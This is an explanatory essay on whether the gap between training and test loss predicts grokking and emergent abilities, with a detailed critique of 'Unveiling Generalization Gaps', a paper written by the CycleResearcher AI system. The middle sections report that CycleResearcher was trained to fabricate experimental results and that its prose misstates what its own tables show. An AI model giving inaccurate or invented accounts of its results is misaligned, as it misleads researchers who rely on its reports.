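# Can the gap between training and test loss predict grokking and emergent abilities?

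## What are the generalisation gap, grokking and emergence?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training changes those numbers step by step until the outputs fit a set of examples. The generalisation gap is the network's average error on unseen examples minus its average error on the training examples. Grokking is a pattern in which some networks fit their training examples early, fail on unseen ones for a long time, and then, often abruptly, begin to answer the unseen ones correctly. Emergence is a looser term for abilities that appear suddenly, either from one model size to the next or during a single training run.

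The gap account proposes that the gap between training and test loss, plotted against training steps, has a characteristic shape that identifies the phase of training and predicts grokking and emergence. Four measures summarise this shape: peak height, inflection point, area and length. Judging the proposal requires exact definitions of its terms, including "predict".

### Loss, accuracy and the gap

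An experimenter splits the examples into a training set, which is used to adjust the model's weights, and a test set, which is used only to check the model. The check matters because very different solutions can get a perfect score on the training set. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives a small example in arithmetic modulo 5, where numbers wrap round to 0 after 4. Suppose the training set contains 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 4 = 0 and 3 + 4 = 2. A lookup table of these answers and the rule of addition both make no training errors, but only the rule gives the right answer, 1, for the unseen sum 2 + 4.

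For each input, a classifier gives every possible answer a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The usual measure of error is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability on the correct answer:

loss = −ln p(correct)

The loss on each example is measured in nats. It is 0 if the model gives the correct answer a probability of 1, 0.693 if the probability is 0.5, and 4.605 if it is 0.01. The training loss is the average over the training set, and the test loss is the average over the test set.

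A network that spreads its probability evenly over K classes gives the correct one a probability of 1/K, so its loss on every example is −ln(1/K) = ln K. For 97 classes, this chance loss is ln 97 = 4.575 nats. It is the natural starting level for an untrained network, but confident mistakes can push the test loss far above it. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of one in a million, its loss on that example is 13.8 nats, about three times the chance loss.

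Accuracy is the share of examples on which the correct answer has the highest probability, and it can stay constant while the loss changes a lot. Zhao imagines a model whose probability for the correct class rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test example while some wrong class stays slightly ahead. The loss falls from 4.6 to 0.8 nats, but accuracy remains zero. At the other extreme, a network with perfect training accuracy can have any training loss between zero and chance level, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) point out in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*. With 97 classes, a network that always assigns 2% probability to the correct answer and about 1.02% to each of the others has perfect accuracy, yet its loss is 3.9 nats.

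The generalisation gap at step t is then

G(t) = test loss(t) − training loss(t)

The gap is usually positive, meaning that the network does worse on unseen examples. It can be negative, for instance near the start of training, when the network has learned neither set and chance differences in the split determine which has the lower loss. The gap account takes the absolute value, which removes the sign. This matters little for the tasks described below, because the test loss is well above the training loss for most of the period of interest. Subtracting the losses removes more information, because the result doesn't show how large either loss is. The gap is zero both for a network at chance on both sets and for one that answers everything perfectly, and losses of 0.1 and 4.1 nats give the same gap as losses of 3 and 7.

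### Modular addition and weight decay

Most research on grokking uses modular arithmetic. The network receives two whole numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1, where p is usually a prime, and has to give the remainder when a + b is divided by p. Modulo 97, for example, 50 + 60 = 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. The experimenter trains the network on a random part of the table and tests it on the rest. Zhao notes that because both parts come from the same table, a network that fits the first and fails on the second has not captured the rule, and the failure can't be explained by a difference in where the examples came from.

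A widely used version comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues' *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the type of network used in today's language models, on addition modulo 113. The training set was 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. Every update used the whole training set, so one epoch (a pass through the training data) was also one step.

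They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight by multiplying it by 1 − ηλ at each update, in addition to the change made to reduce the loss. Here η is the learning rate, or step size, and λ is the strength of the decay. Nanda and colleagues set η = 0.001 and λ = 1, so decay shrinks each weight by 0.1% per step. Decay alone would reduce a weight to 37% of its original size in 1,000 steps.

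Weight decay matters most after the network has fitted its training set. The training loss then has little effect on the weights, but weight decay keeps shrinking them. Zhao describes the result as a slow drift among solutions that all fit the training data, towards those with smaller weights. A rule that covers many examples can need less weight than memorising each answer separately. According to Google PAIR, a research group at Google, a network with too little weight decay continues to overfit, and adding more pushes it to generalise after it has memorised.

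Grokking can occur without weight decay, as it did in the best-known example. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) proves for a simplified model that delayed generalisation can occur with no weight decay, and that too much weight decay can prevent the network from reaching a given test accuracy. However, Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking on their task without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions).

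### The discovery of grokking

That example comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). The team discovered the effect at OpenAI and named it with a verb from Robert Heinlein's novel *Stranger in a Strange Land*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 400,000 parameters, excluding embeddings, on the tables of about a dozen operations. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, without digits or order, so the task resembled filling in a Sudoku.

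In the main run, the model trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. Training accuracy came close to 100% in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. Test loss, by contrast, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then began to fall.

Power and colleagues found this behaviour typical when the training set was close to the smallest size from which the network could generalise within the training budget. With more data, the training and test curves stayed closer together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training examples but never generalised within the budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

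Nanda and colleagues' training run on addition modulo 113 followed the same pattern over fewer steps. The network had memorised its training set by about step 1,400 and generalised at around step 10,000.

The grokking delay is the number of steps between those two events. It was nearly a million steps in the first run and about 8,600 in the second. These figures depend on how the delay is measured. *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) counts from when training accuracy comes within 5% of its maximum to when test accuracy does. Zhao instead divides the second time by the first, which gives a ratio of roughly 1,000 for Power and colleagues' run and 7 for Nanda and colleagues'. Zhao also warns that moving the accuracy threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 can change the reported delay.

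Grokking also has no strict definition or agreed minimum, as Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*. Researchers tend to consider a run more grokking-like when the delay is longer, the training fit is closer to perfect and the jump is more abrupt. Jeffares and van der Schaar stress that grokking occurs mostly on small algorithmic datasets, and that in typical large-scale training the test curve closely follows the training curve. Gning and Dohmatob caution against inferring causes from the curves, because fitting the data, learning a useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and the delays between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

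### Two senses of emergence

The standard definition of emergence, from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), counts an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, and performance jumped at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at 68 billion. Plots of such results show model size or training compute on the horizontal axis, and each point is a different, finished model.

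Researchers dispute how sharp these jumps are. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that some of them become gradual when the score gives credit for partial progress. It also notes that "emergence" can refer to abilities that developers never explicitly trained a model to have. That definition doesn't specify when the abilities appear.

Emergence during training differs in that the horizontal axis shows the steps of one run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied it in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from many points in training. The study used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The probability of the correct next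 symbol stayed very small and then jumped from one checkpoint to the next, at a step that varied from run to run. Some runs of the smaller models never made this jump. All ten runs did at each of the two largest sizes, and larger models made it earlier on average.

This suggests how one sense can produce the other. If larger models tend to acquire the ability earlier, and every run stops at the same step, comparing the finished models will show that the large ones have the ability and the small ones lack it.

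Grokking resembles emergence during training, but the sudden drop occurs in a different loss. When Baherwani and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial tasks, the training loss showed plateaus and sudden drops. In grokking, the test loss drops late, long after the training loss has fallen. A sudden gain in ability therefore need not change the gap between training and test loss.

### Describing, detecting and forecasting a transition

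"The curve predicts grokking" can mean at least three things, which call for different evidence.

The weakest is description, in which someone looks at a completed run and says where the transition was and what the curves did around it. Baherwani and colleagues locate the point of emergence this way, by searching the saved checkpoints after training. One of Nanda and colleagues' measures, the network's loss when only certain frequencies remain in its output, improves before the test loss does. But they chose those frequencies by examining the finished network, so nobody could have computed the measure in this form during the run. They say that they cannot predict "ex ante" when the transition will come.

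Detection means recognising the transition as it happens, from data up to the present step, and it needs a rule fixed beforehand. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) defines the start of grokking as the first of two consecutive evaluations with test accuracy of at least 0.70. That rule would work for detection, with a delay of one evaluation, because a live observer has to wait for the second evaluation to confirm the first.

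The shape measures of the gap account have the same problem. An observer can identify a peak only after the curve has fallen some way from it, and cannot measure the full area or length of a transition until the transition ends. Anyone who claims that these measures predict grokking therefore needs to state the earliest step at which an observer could have known them.

A forecast predicts what will happen at a later training step and is tested on runs that weren't used to build the method. For example, *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) predicts the step at which grokking occurs from a statistic of the network's internal state. It reports the percentage error against the number of steps still to go, for ten runs held out one at a time. The lead time is the number of steps between a warning and the event. A warning with no lead time is a detection,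 even if it comes early in training.

Scoring a warning also requires negative runs, in which the event never happens. The false-alarm rate is the share of these runs in which the warning still goes off. Ootani's results show why accuracy on successful runs is not enough. At the weakest weight decay in the study, 10 of 12 runs of the smallest model grokked within 15,000 epochs, but only 1 of 12 runs of the largest did. A rule that always predicted grokking would catch every success in both models, but it would be right about 10 of the 12 runs for the smallest model and only 1 of the 12 for the largest. "Never" here means "not within the training budget", since a run that stops at epoch 15,000 might have grokked at 20,000. Ootani therefore treats such runs as censored, a statistical term meaning that observation ended before the event was seen.

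Rounding differences may also make individual runs hard to predict. Ootani reports that changing only the floating-point environment, the way the hardware and software round numbers, reversed whether the model grokked for 16–19% of random seeds, while the overall rate of grokking stayed statistically the same. For those seeds, the settings and starting weights do not determine the outcome, so a forecast would have to use measurements from the run itself, taken after the effects of rounding had begun to show in them.

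## What does the gap account claim, and what did its experiments show?

The gap account is an attempt to forecast grokking from training and test losses, which almost every training run already records. It comes from *Unveiling Generalization Gaps*, a short paper that an AI system wrote. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2024) printed the paper in an appendix to *CycleResearcher* as a sample of the system's work.

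### How the paper came about

CycleResearcher is a family of language models that write machine-learning papers. Weng and colleagues first trained the models on about 12,700 papers accepted at leading conferences, then trained them further in a loop modelled on peer review. A model wrote three versions of a paper from the same list of references, and a second model, CycleReviewer, scored each one. The training pushed the writing model towards the best-scoring version and away from the worst. To speed this up, the team had the model invent its experimental results. They warn that these results "are fabricated and do not represent real experimental data", and on the project page they recommend carrying out the proposed experiments.

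The paper in the appendix is an exception. Weng and colleagues describe its experiments as "genuine and valid". They report that the smallest CycleResearcher model, with 12 billion parameters, wrote the motivation, main idea, title, abstract, introduction and method, and planned six groups of experiments. OpenAI's o1-preview model then wrote the experiment code with the help of AI Scientist, a separate system for automated research. This stage cost about $20 and took six hours on a single A100 GPU server. The team gave the results and figures in one file to the CycleResearcher model, which wrote the analysis, related work and conclusion.

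The paper's numbers therefore deserve more trust than its prose. CycleResearcher had learned to discuss results it had made up, and several of its statements about the real results contradict the tables they refer to. Nobody appears to have published a replication, so those tables are the only direct evidence for the account.

AI Scientist works from code templates, including one for grokking. According to *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026), this template creates four datasets, trains a transformer on each, and returns the training loss, the test loss and the number of steps to perfect test accuracy. *Unveiling Generalization Gaps* labels its tasks x_div_y, x_minus_y, x_plus_y and permutation. pradachan's *AI-Scientist*, a copy of the code on the sharing site Hugging Face, contains result files with the same four names, so the paper's experiments very probably used this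 template.

### The four measures

An early passage of *Unveiling Generalization Gaps* defines the gap as training loss minus test loss, with its sign. The four measures use the absolute value, |G(t)|:

peak height = the maximum of |G(t)| over the run

inflection point = a step t at which |G(t)|″ > ε, with ε = 0.01

area = ∫ |G(t)| dt, from t₁ to t₂

length = t₂ − t₁

The two strokes mean the second derivative, the rate at which the curve's slope changes. The limits t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of the period in which the gap meets the inflection condition. Area and length therefore depend on the inflection rule, so any fault in it affects three of the four measures.

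The rule can flag points that are not inflection points. At an inflection point, a curve switches between bending downwards and upwards, so its second derivative changes sign. The rule only checks whether the second derivative exceeds a small positive number, ε, which is true wherever the curve bends upwards strongly enough. That may be a long stretch with no inflection point. The text also calls ε a "gradient threshold", which would suit a rule about the slope, the first derivative.

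*Grokking Explained* (2025) instead uses inflection points in the test performance curve to define grokking itself. Test performance starts to rise from its low level at a point α₀ and comes close to the final training performance by a later point α₁. It must then stay there for much longer than the rise took. An observer can confirm this only afterwards, but both points mark the improvement on unseen examples, whereas a bend in the gap can have other causes, including a change in the training loss.

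### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter measures the gap every 1,000 steps and gets 0, 4, 8, 8, 6, 2 and 0 nats. The second derivative at each interior point is approximately the sum of the gaps just before and after it minus twice the gap at that point, all divided by the square of the time between measurements. If time is counted in thousands of steps, the divisor is 1.

| Step | Gap (nats) | Second derivative, time in thousands of steps |
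|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0 |
| 2,000 | 8 | −4 |
| 3,000 | 8 | −2 |
| 4,000 | 6 | −2 |
| 5,000 | 2 | +2 |
| 6,000 | 0 | – |

The peak height is 8 nats, and the whole rise and fall lasts 6,000 steps. Joining the points with straight lines gives average heights of 2, 6, 8, 7, 4 and 1 nats for the six intervals, which add up to 28. Each interval lasts 1,000 steps, so the area under the curve is 28,000 nat-steps.

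The inflection rule fires only at step 5,000, where the second derivative is 2, although the curve switches from bending downwards to bending upwards somewhere between steps 4,000 and 5,000. By step 5,000 the gap has already fallen from 8 nats to 2. Calculating the second derivative there also requires the measurement from step 6,000, when the gap is zero, so a live warning based on the rule would come after the transition.

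The result also depends on the unit of time, which *Unveiling Generalization Gaps* does not give for its threshold. If time is counted in single steps, the divisor is 1,000 × 1,000, and the second derivative at step 5,000 is 0.000002. This is far below the threshold of 0.01, so the rule never fires on the same curve.

If the definitions are applied strictly, the condition holds at only one measured point, so t₁ and t₂ are both 5,000, and the area and length are both zero. The figures of 28,000 and 6,000 come from choosing the start and end by eye. A usable definition would need a fixed unit of time, a fixed interval between measurements, some smoothing, and a rule for where a transition starts and stops.

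### Claims about phases, scale and emergence

The paper's central hypothesis is that grokking and emergent abilities occur when the gap takes "a certain form". According to the paper, the shape of the curve determines whether a run ends in grokking, and the measures could give practitioners an early indication of how a model will behave. The paper does not specify the form, for instance as a range of peak heights or a minimum area, so the hypothesis gives no prediction for a new run.

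The most specific claim is that training has three phases. From step 0 to 3,000, the gap stays roughly constant, with the test loss above the training loss. From step 3,000 to 4,000, the gap increases steeply, which is interpreted in the text as the transition from overfitting to generalisation. The gap peaks at step 4,000, then shrinks until step 5,000 while performance improves on both sets.

The interpretation of the middle phase is hard to accept. After a network has fitted its training set, the training loss is close to zero, so the gap is roughly equal to the test loss. A steep increase in the gap then means that the network is getting worse on unseen examples. Generalisation, as measured by the loss, would begin when the gap peaks and starts to fall. Part of the evidence for the phases is also missing, since the text describes a red and a blue shaded region in figures that it cites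 only as "??".

CycleResearcher also wrote that larger networks have higher peaks and larger areas and reach the inflection point sooner. Its outline for the paper describes emergent abilities as a form of grokking and claims that both have the same mathematical form. The finished paper doesn't derive this form or include any experiments on language models.

It also claimed a link with double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises, and then falls again as a model grows or trains for longer. But the text describes a network whose performance improves with more parameters, levels off and eventually gets worse, which leaves out the second fall in error. No table supports the claim. The text also gives no numbers for its comparison of cross-entropy with squared error on the permutation task, and concludes only that the two losses produce different dynamics.

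### The setup and its contradictions

According to the paper's description of its experiments, the network was a multilayer perceptron, a stack of fully connected layers, with three layers of width 50. It trained for 7,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.05, a batch size of 50,000 and a dropout rate of 0.3, so it ignored a random 30% of its units at each training step. The methods section gives only ranges for the number of steps (5,000 to 7,000), the weight decay (0.05 to 0.5) and the dropout rate (0.1 to 0.3). According to that section, the test loss was measured every 100 steps.

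It is unclear which kind of network produced the tables in *Unveiling Generalization Gaps*. The template trains a transformer, and the paper's discussion refers to "our simple MCNs and Transformers". But according to its limitations section, the study covers fully connected layers and leaves out self-attention, the main component of a transformer.

The size of the data is also uncertain. The text gives 600,000 training examples per task for an experiment that doubled the datasets. The template's arithmetic tasks work modulo 97, which allows at most 9,409 different input pairs, and 600,000 different pairs would require a modulus of at least 775. The figure may include repeated examples, or CycleResearcher may have made it up when planning the experiments.

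Many of the reported values end in .33 or .67, which suggests that they are averages over three runs. The tables do not show how much the runs varied, so a reader cannot tell whether small differences are larger than the normal variation between runs.

### Test loss below training loss

*Unveiling Generalization Gaps* first reports results for the baseline networks at the end of training. The training loss was 0.0194 and the test loss 0.0182 on division, 0.0795 and 0.0486 on subtraction, and 0.5552 and 0.1653 on addition. In all three tasks, the networks did better on unseen examples than on their training examples. Test loss minus training loss is therefore negative, at −0.0012, −0.0309 and −0.3899 respectively. The table omits the minus signs because the account takes the absolute value of the gap.

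Dropout is a likely cause. In *evaluating on training data gives different loss*, mgilson (2017) asked a statistics forum why a program's reported training loss differed from the loss on the same data afterwards. The reply quoted two reasons from the documentation of Keras, a neural network library. Dropout is active during training but off during testing, which raises the reported training loss. That loss is also an average over batches seen while the network was still changing, so it includes results from earlier, usually worse, versions. Either effect can push the training loss above the test loss in a network that generalises well.

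This bias matters for the gap account. The addition network's final gap of 0.39 nats looks like mild overfitting but is the opposite, and every further 1,000 steps at that level would add 390 nat-steps to the area. Experimenters can avoid it by measuring both losses on the same frozen network with dropout off, and by keeping the sign of the gap.

The accuracy figures contain smaller errors. Training and test accuracy on division are both 1.0000, but the table lists a gap of 0.0032. On subtraction they are 0.9945 and 0.9968, a difference of 0.0023, but the table lists 0.0017.

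High final accuracy also does not show that these networks grokked. A network that learned the training and test examples at the same time would reach the same accuracy. Evidence of grokking would be a long delay between fitting the training set and generalising, and the paper gives no number for when either happened. Its figure caption refers to "characteristic grokking behavior" in the loss curves for division. The template's output includes the number of steps to perfect test accuracy, so at least one of the two numbers needed to calculate the delay was probably available.

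### Peaks close to chance loss

The clearest pattern in the results is in the peak heights. The table below lists the measures *Unveiling Generalization Gaps* reports for the doubled datasets, next to the chance loss for each of the template's tasks.

| Task | Possible answers | Chance loss | Peak height | Inflection point | Area | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Division | 97 | 4.575 | 4.695 | 70.00 | 179.13 | 673.67 |
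| Subtraction | 97 | 4.575 | 4.693 | 70.00 | 185.32 | 663.00 |
| Addition | 97 | 4.575 | 4.702 | 67.33 | 164.43 | 656.33 |
| Permutations | 120 | 4.787 | 4.929 | 65.00 | 290.80 | 669.67 |

In the permutation task, the model must predict the result of applying two reorderings of five elements in sequence. Five elements can be ordered in 120 ways, so there are 120 possible answers and 14,400 input pairs. *ILDR* (2026), a study of early signs of grokking, reports the same numbers for its version of the task.

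All four peaks are between 0.12 and 0.14 nats above the chance loss. The permutation peak is 0.23 nats higher than the average arithmetic peak, and the chance losses differ by 0.21 nats. A network would have a gap of about this size if it fitted its training examples almost perfectly but still predicted unseen ones about as well as a uniform guess.

The match is an inference, because the paper does not state the modulus or the number of elements in a permutation. If the networks trained on 600,000 different arithmetic examples, the chance loss would have been at least ln 775 = 6.65 nats, and the match would be a coincidence. The template's task sizes are the simpler explanation, since they account for both the height of the peaks and the difference between the two kinds of task.

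If that explanation is right, the peak height in these runs mostly depends on the number of possible answers, which is known before training starts. Any network that memorised its training set while still guessing on the rest would have about the same peak, whether or not it later generalised. The peak can also rise far above chance when a network makes confident mistakes, and what determines its height in general is a separate question.

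### Inflections at the wrong time

The inflection points in the table are between 65 and 70, which doesn't match the text's transition between steps 3,000 and 4,000 in any of three possible units. If the values are in steps, the inflection comes about 3,000 steps too early, and before the first scheduled measurement of the test loss at step 100. If they count measurements made every 100 steps, the inflection comes between steps 6,500 and 7,000, after the last phase ends, and the lengths in the same table, about 656 to 674, would exceed 65,000 steps in a run of 7,000. If the unit is ten steps, the lengths fit within the run, but the inflection comes between steps 650 and 700, still well before the claimed transition.

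The areas also cast doubt on what the rule detected. If area and length use the same unit of time, dividing area by length gives the average gap during the supposed transition. This average is between 0.25 and 0.28 nats for the three arithmetic tasks and 0.43 for permutations. The gap peaked at 4.7 to 4.9 nats, so it must have been small for most of the period. The period looks like a brief spike followed by a long, nearly flat stretch, and the rule counted all of it as the transition.

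Random noise could produce such a result. Suppose the true gap is constant, each measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.01 nats, and time is counted in measurements. The second derivative then has a standard deviation of √6 × 0.01 ≈ 0.024, and it exceeds the threshold of 0.01 at about a third of the points. If the program took the first and last of these points as t₁ and t₂, the "transition" would cover almost the whole run even though the true gap never changed.

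*Unveiling Generalization Gaps* also states that doubling the dataset extended the middle phase, but it reports no measurements for the same tasks before the doubling. The only other lengths it reports for this phase come from a comparison of network settings. They are between 974 and 1,390, longer than those for the doubled datasets. However, the two sets of experiments may have used different units, in which case their lengths can't be compared.

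### The "small" and "large" networks

*Unveiling Generalization Gaps* compares four configurations to study the effect of settings. The baseline has a peak height of 4.736, an area of 2,523.81 and a length of 988.0. The configuration with a tuned learning rate has a peak height of 4.732, an area of 696.59 and a length of 973.67. The one with dropout has a peak height of 4.731, an area of 740.43 and a length of 985.67. The "final" configuration has a peak height of 4.699, an area of 2,324.55 and a length of 1,389.67.

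According to the caption, the measures are largely consistent across different architectures. The peaks are within 1% of each other, as they would be if the number of possible answers determined their height. But the area is 3.6 times as large for the baseline as for the network with the tuned learning rate. If area reflected something basic about grokking, the paper would need to explain this difference, or at least show the accuracy curves of both networks, and it does neither.

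A separate experiment, meant to show the effect of scale, compares a "small" and a "large" network. But the small network's values are exactly those of the baseline, and the large network's are exactly those of the final configuration, which the paper elsewhere describes as the best combination of learning rate and weight decay found in a search. The paper gives no parameter counts, so the two networks may have been the same size. Even if they were not, they probably differed in other settings that affect grokking.

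The conclusions also don't match the numbers. CycleResearcher wrote that larger networks have higher peaks and larger areas, but the large network's peak is 0.037 nats lower than the smaller network's, and its area is 8% smaller. Only its length is greater, by 41%, and that may be because its run was longer. CycleResearcher reported runs of 5,000 to 7,000 steps, and the two lengths are about 19.8% of the shortest run and 19.9% of the longest. If the program saved the losses every five steps, those runs would have 1,000 and 1,400 measurements, and the inflection rule would have marked about 99% of each as the transition.

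The scale table contains only measures of the gap, with no test accuracy for either network, so even a correct comparison of the two sizes would provide little evidence about emergence over scale.

### Networks that failed to generalise

The most informative results for a prediction test come from experiments in which the networks did badly on unseen examples. One of these experiments compared three ways of setting the starting weights. Random initialisation gave a final training loss of 0.456 and a final test loss of 7.812, structured initialisation gave 0.231 and 5.408, and tuned initialisation gave 0.0013 and 14.056. All three test losses are above the chance loss of 4.575 for arithmetic modulo 97. The tuned network was making extremely confident mistakes, since a loss of 14.056 nats corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million for the correct answer.

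*Unveiling Generalization Gaps* draws the opposite conclusion, saying that the random and structured networks had larger gaps than the tuned one. Subtracting the losses gives a gap of 7.4 nats for the random network, 5.2 for the structured one and 14.1 for the tuned one. The paper also says the tuned network converged faster, in 5,000 steps rather than 7,000, but it had converged only on its training set. The stated run lengths range from 5,000 to 7,000 steps, so these figures may just be the steps at which training stopped.

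A run's peak height cannot be smaller than its final gap, so these three networks had peaks of at least 7.4, 5.2 and 14.1 nats, compared with 4.7 to 4.9 in the tables of shape measures. The network with the highest peak in the paper ended with a test loss three times the chance level. It would also be risky to conclude from these numbers alone that a high peak is a sign of failure, because the test loss in Power and colleagues' original division run rose for almost 100,000 steps before the network grokked.

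Another experiment compares dropout and weight decay. Its table reports the gap in accuracy, so the values can't be compared with the paper's other gaps.

| Regularisation | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference | Gap as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.76% | 1.51% | 96.25 points | 96.25 points |
| Weight decay | 97.24% | 0.46% | 96.78 points | 66.78 points |
| Dropout | 99.61% | 11.41% | 88.20 points | 88.20 points |
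| Both | 57.84% | 0.11% | 57.73 points | 57.73 points |

A uniform guess among 97 answers would be right 1.03% of the time, so only the network with dropout did clearly better than chance. Yet the text states that weight decay raised test accuracy and helped generalisation more than dropout did. The printed gap for weight decay also appears to have a wrong digit. The network with both kinds of regularisation had the smallest gap but the lowest test accuracy of the four. Its gap is small because it also did much worse on its training set. This is a general weakness of using the gap alone, and the text cautions against putting too much emphasis on the gap.

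These networks could have served as negative examples, at least within a budget of about 7,000 steps. Comparing them with the successful baseline runs could have provided a first test of the account, for instance by testing a rule that predicts grokking when the area exceeds some value by step 2,000. The paper does not report the area, length or inflection point for any of the failed networks, and it does not test such a rule on either group.

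## What shape does the gap take when a network groks, and why?

In a typical grokking run on modular arithmetic, the gap rises while the network memorises its training set, stays high for a long time, and falls when the network generalises. For most of the run, the training loss is close to zero, so the gap almost equals the test loss. Explaining the gap's shape therefore requires explaining why the test loss is high, why it stays high while the network changes internally, and what finally brings it down.

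### Three stages of one run

Nanda and colleagues could follow these internal changes because they had worked out the algorithm their network ended up with. The network treats numbers as angles on a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, so adding two numbers means adding two angles, and going once round the circle takes care of the modulus. Each candidate answer c then gets a score, or logit, made up of terms of the form

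cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

Each term peaks at 1 when c is the right answer, but a single frequency can separate the candidates poorly. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 still scores 0.998. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its two terms add up to about 0.008, compared with 2 for the right answer. The main network used five frequencies. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) reports the same algorithm for subtraction modulo 97, which is very probably one of the tasks behind the gap account.

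Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to define two progress measures, quantities that change steadily while the ordinary curves stay flat. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five frequencies remain in the output, and it falls as the rule becomes usable. Excluded loss is the training loss after removing those frequencies. It stays low while the network only memorises, because memorising hardly uses them, and rises once the network relies on the rule even for its training examples.

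| | Memorisation, epochs 0–1,400 | Circuit formation, epochs 1,400–9,400 | Cleanup, epochs 9,400–14,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | falls to near zero | flat | near zero |
| Test loss | high | flat and high | drops suddenly |
| Restricted loss | high | starts to fall | keeps falling |
| Excluded loss | falls | rises | levels off |
| Sum of squared weights | rises early | falls smoothly | falls sharply |

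During the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, the network builds the generalising circuit, which computes the rule, but the gap barely reflects this. The test loss drops only during cleanup, when weight decay removes what is left of the memorised answers, and it ends at 0.00000024 nats. The weight norm curve bends at the boundaries between the stages, so it has more visible inflection points than the gap.

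*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) shows the early part in more detail, in a run on the same task. By step 200 the training accuracy was perfect, the test loss had risen and the weight norm was at its maximum. The training loss kept falling rapidly until step 1,500, while the weight norm shrank. The test loss began to fall at step 3,500, and the network generalised well by step 6,000. The continued fall in training loss is not visible in the gap, because once that loss is tiny, making it a thousand times smaller barely changes the gap.

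The early rise in the gap also does little to predict when the gap will fall. In all five of Nanda and colleagues' runs with the main settings, the network had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the timing of circuit formation and cleanup varied between runs.

### Why the network abandons a solution that works

Varma and colleagues offer an explanation for why a network keeps changing after it answers every training example correctly. Cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so the network can still lower its loss by making its logits larger, which makes its answers more confident. Larger logits need larger weights, and weight decay pulls the weights down. These two effects balance at some logit size, which is larger for a circuit that gets large logits out of small weights. Varma and colleagues call this an efficient circuit.

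In their account, the network can fit the training set with either a memorising circuit or a generalising one. The generalising circuit is more efficient but takes longer to learn.

A small calculation shows how this leads the generalising circuit to take over from the memorising one. Suppose there are 97 possible answers, and the weight decay penalty is 0.01 nats per unit of logit from the memorising circuit and 0.0025 per unit from the generalising circuit. (In Varma and colleagues' model, a two-layer network would have this ratio if memorising needed twice the weight norm.) On a training example, both circuits add to the logit of the correct answer. A small increase in that logit reduces the loss by 1 − p times the increase, where p is the probability of the correct answer.

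1. The memorising circuit learns faster, so it grows first. It stops at a logit of 9.16, where 1 − p has fallen to 0.01 and further growth would cost as much as it gained.
2. The generalising circuit can still grow at a profit, because its logit costs only a quarter as much.
3. Its growth pushes 1 − p below 0.01. The memorising logit now costs more than it gains, so it shrinks.
4. The memorising logit reaches zero, and the generalising logit settles at 10.55, where 1 − p is 0.0025.

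The training loss has fallen from 0.010 to 0.0025 nats, too small a change to notice on an ordinary plot. If the memorising circuit gave equally confident wrong answers on the test set, the test loss has fallen from 9.17 to 0.0025. In Varma and colleagues' model, the less efficient circuit either vanishes or survives in a weaker form, depending on how quickly the weight norm grows with the logits.

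Varma and colleagues also simulated the model with one ingredient missing at a time. When all three were present, the generalising circuit began to grow noticeably by step 2,500, and the test loss then fell. When the generalising circuit was less efficient, the test loss stayed high. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the test loss followed the training loss from the start, so there was almost no gap.

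They have better evidence than a simulation for the difference in efficiency. A memorising circuit has to store something extra for each new example, while a rule covers new examples without extra storage. They trained some networks on random labels, which leave nothing to learn but the individual answers, and others on so much data that the rule produced almost all of the output. For the same logit, the memorising networks needed a larger weight norm as the training set grew, and the generalising networks did not. The account also led them to predict, before they observed it, that a network that had grokked would lose the rule if they trained it further on too few examples.

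One of Nanda and colleagues' results only partly fits the account. Their networks never generalised on addition modulo 53 with a weight decay of 1, but did with a weight decay of 5. The smaller table has only 2,809 entries, so the account would suggest that memorising needs only small weights. But Varma and colleagues predict that the strength of weight decay does not affect which circuit is more efficient for a given training set. The result is compatible with this prediction if the weaker decay acted too slowly for the networks to generalise within those runs.

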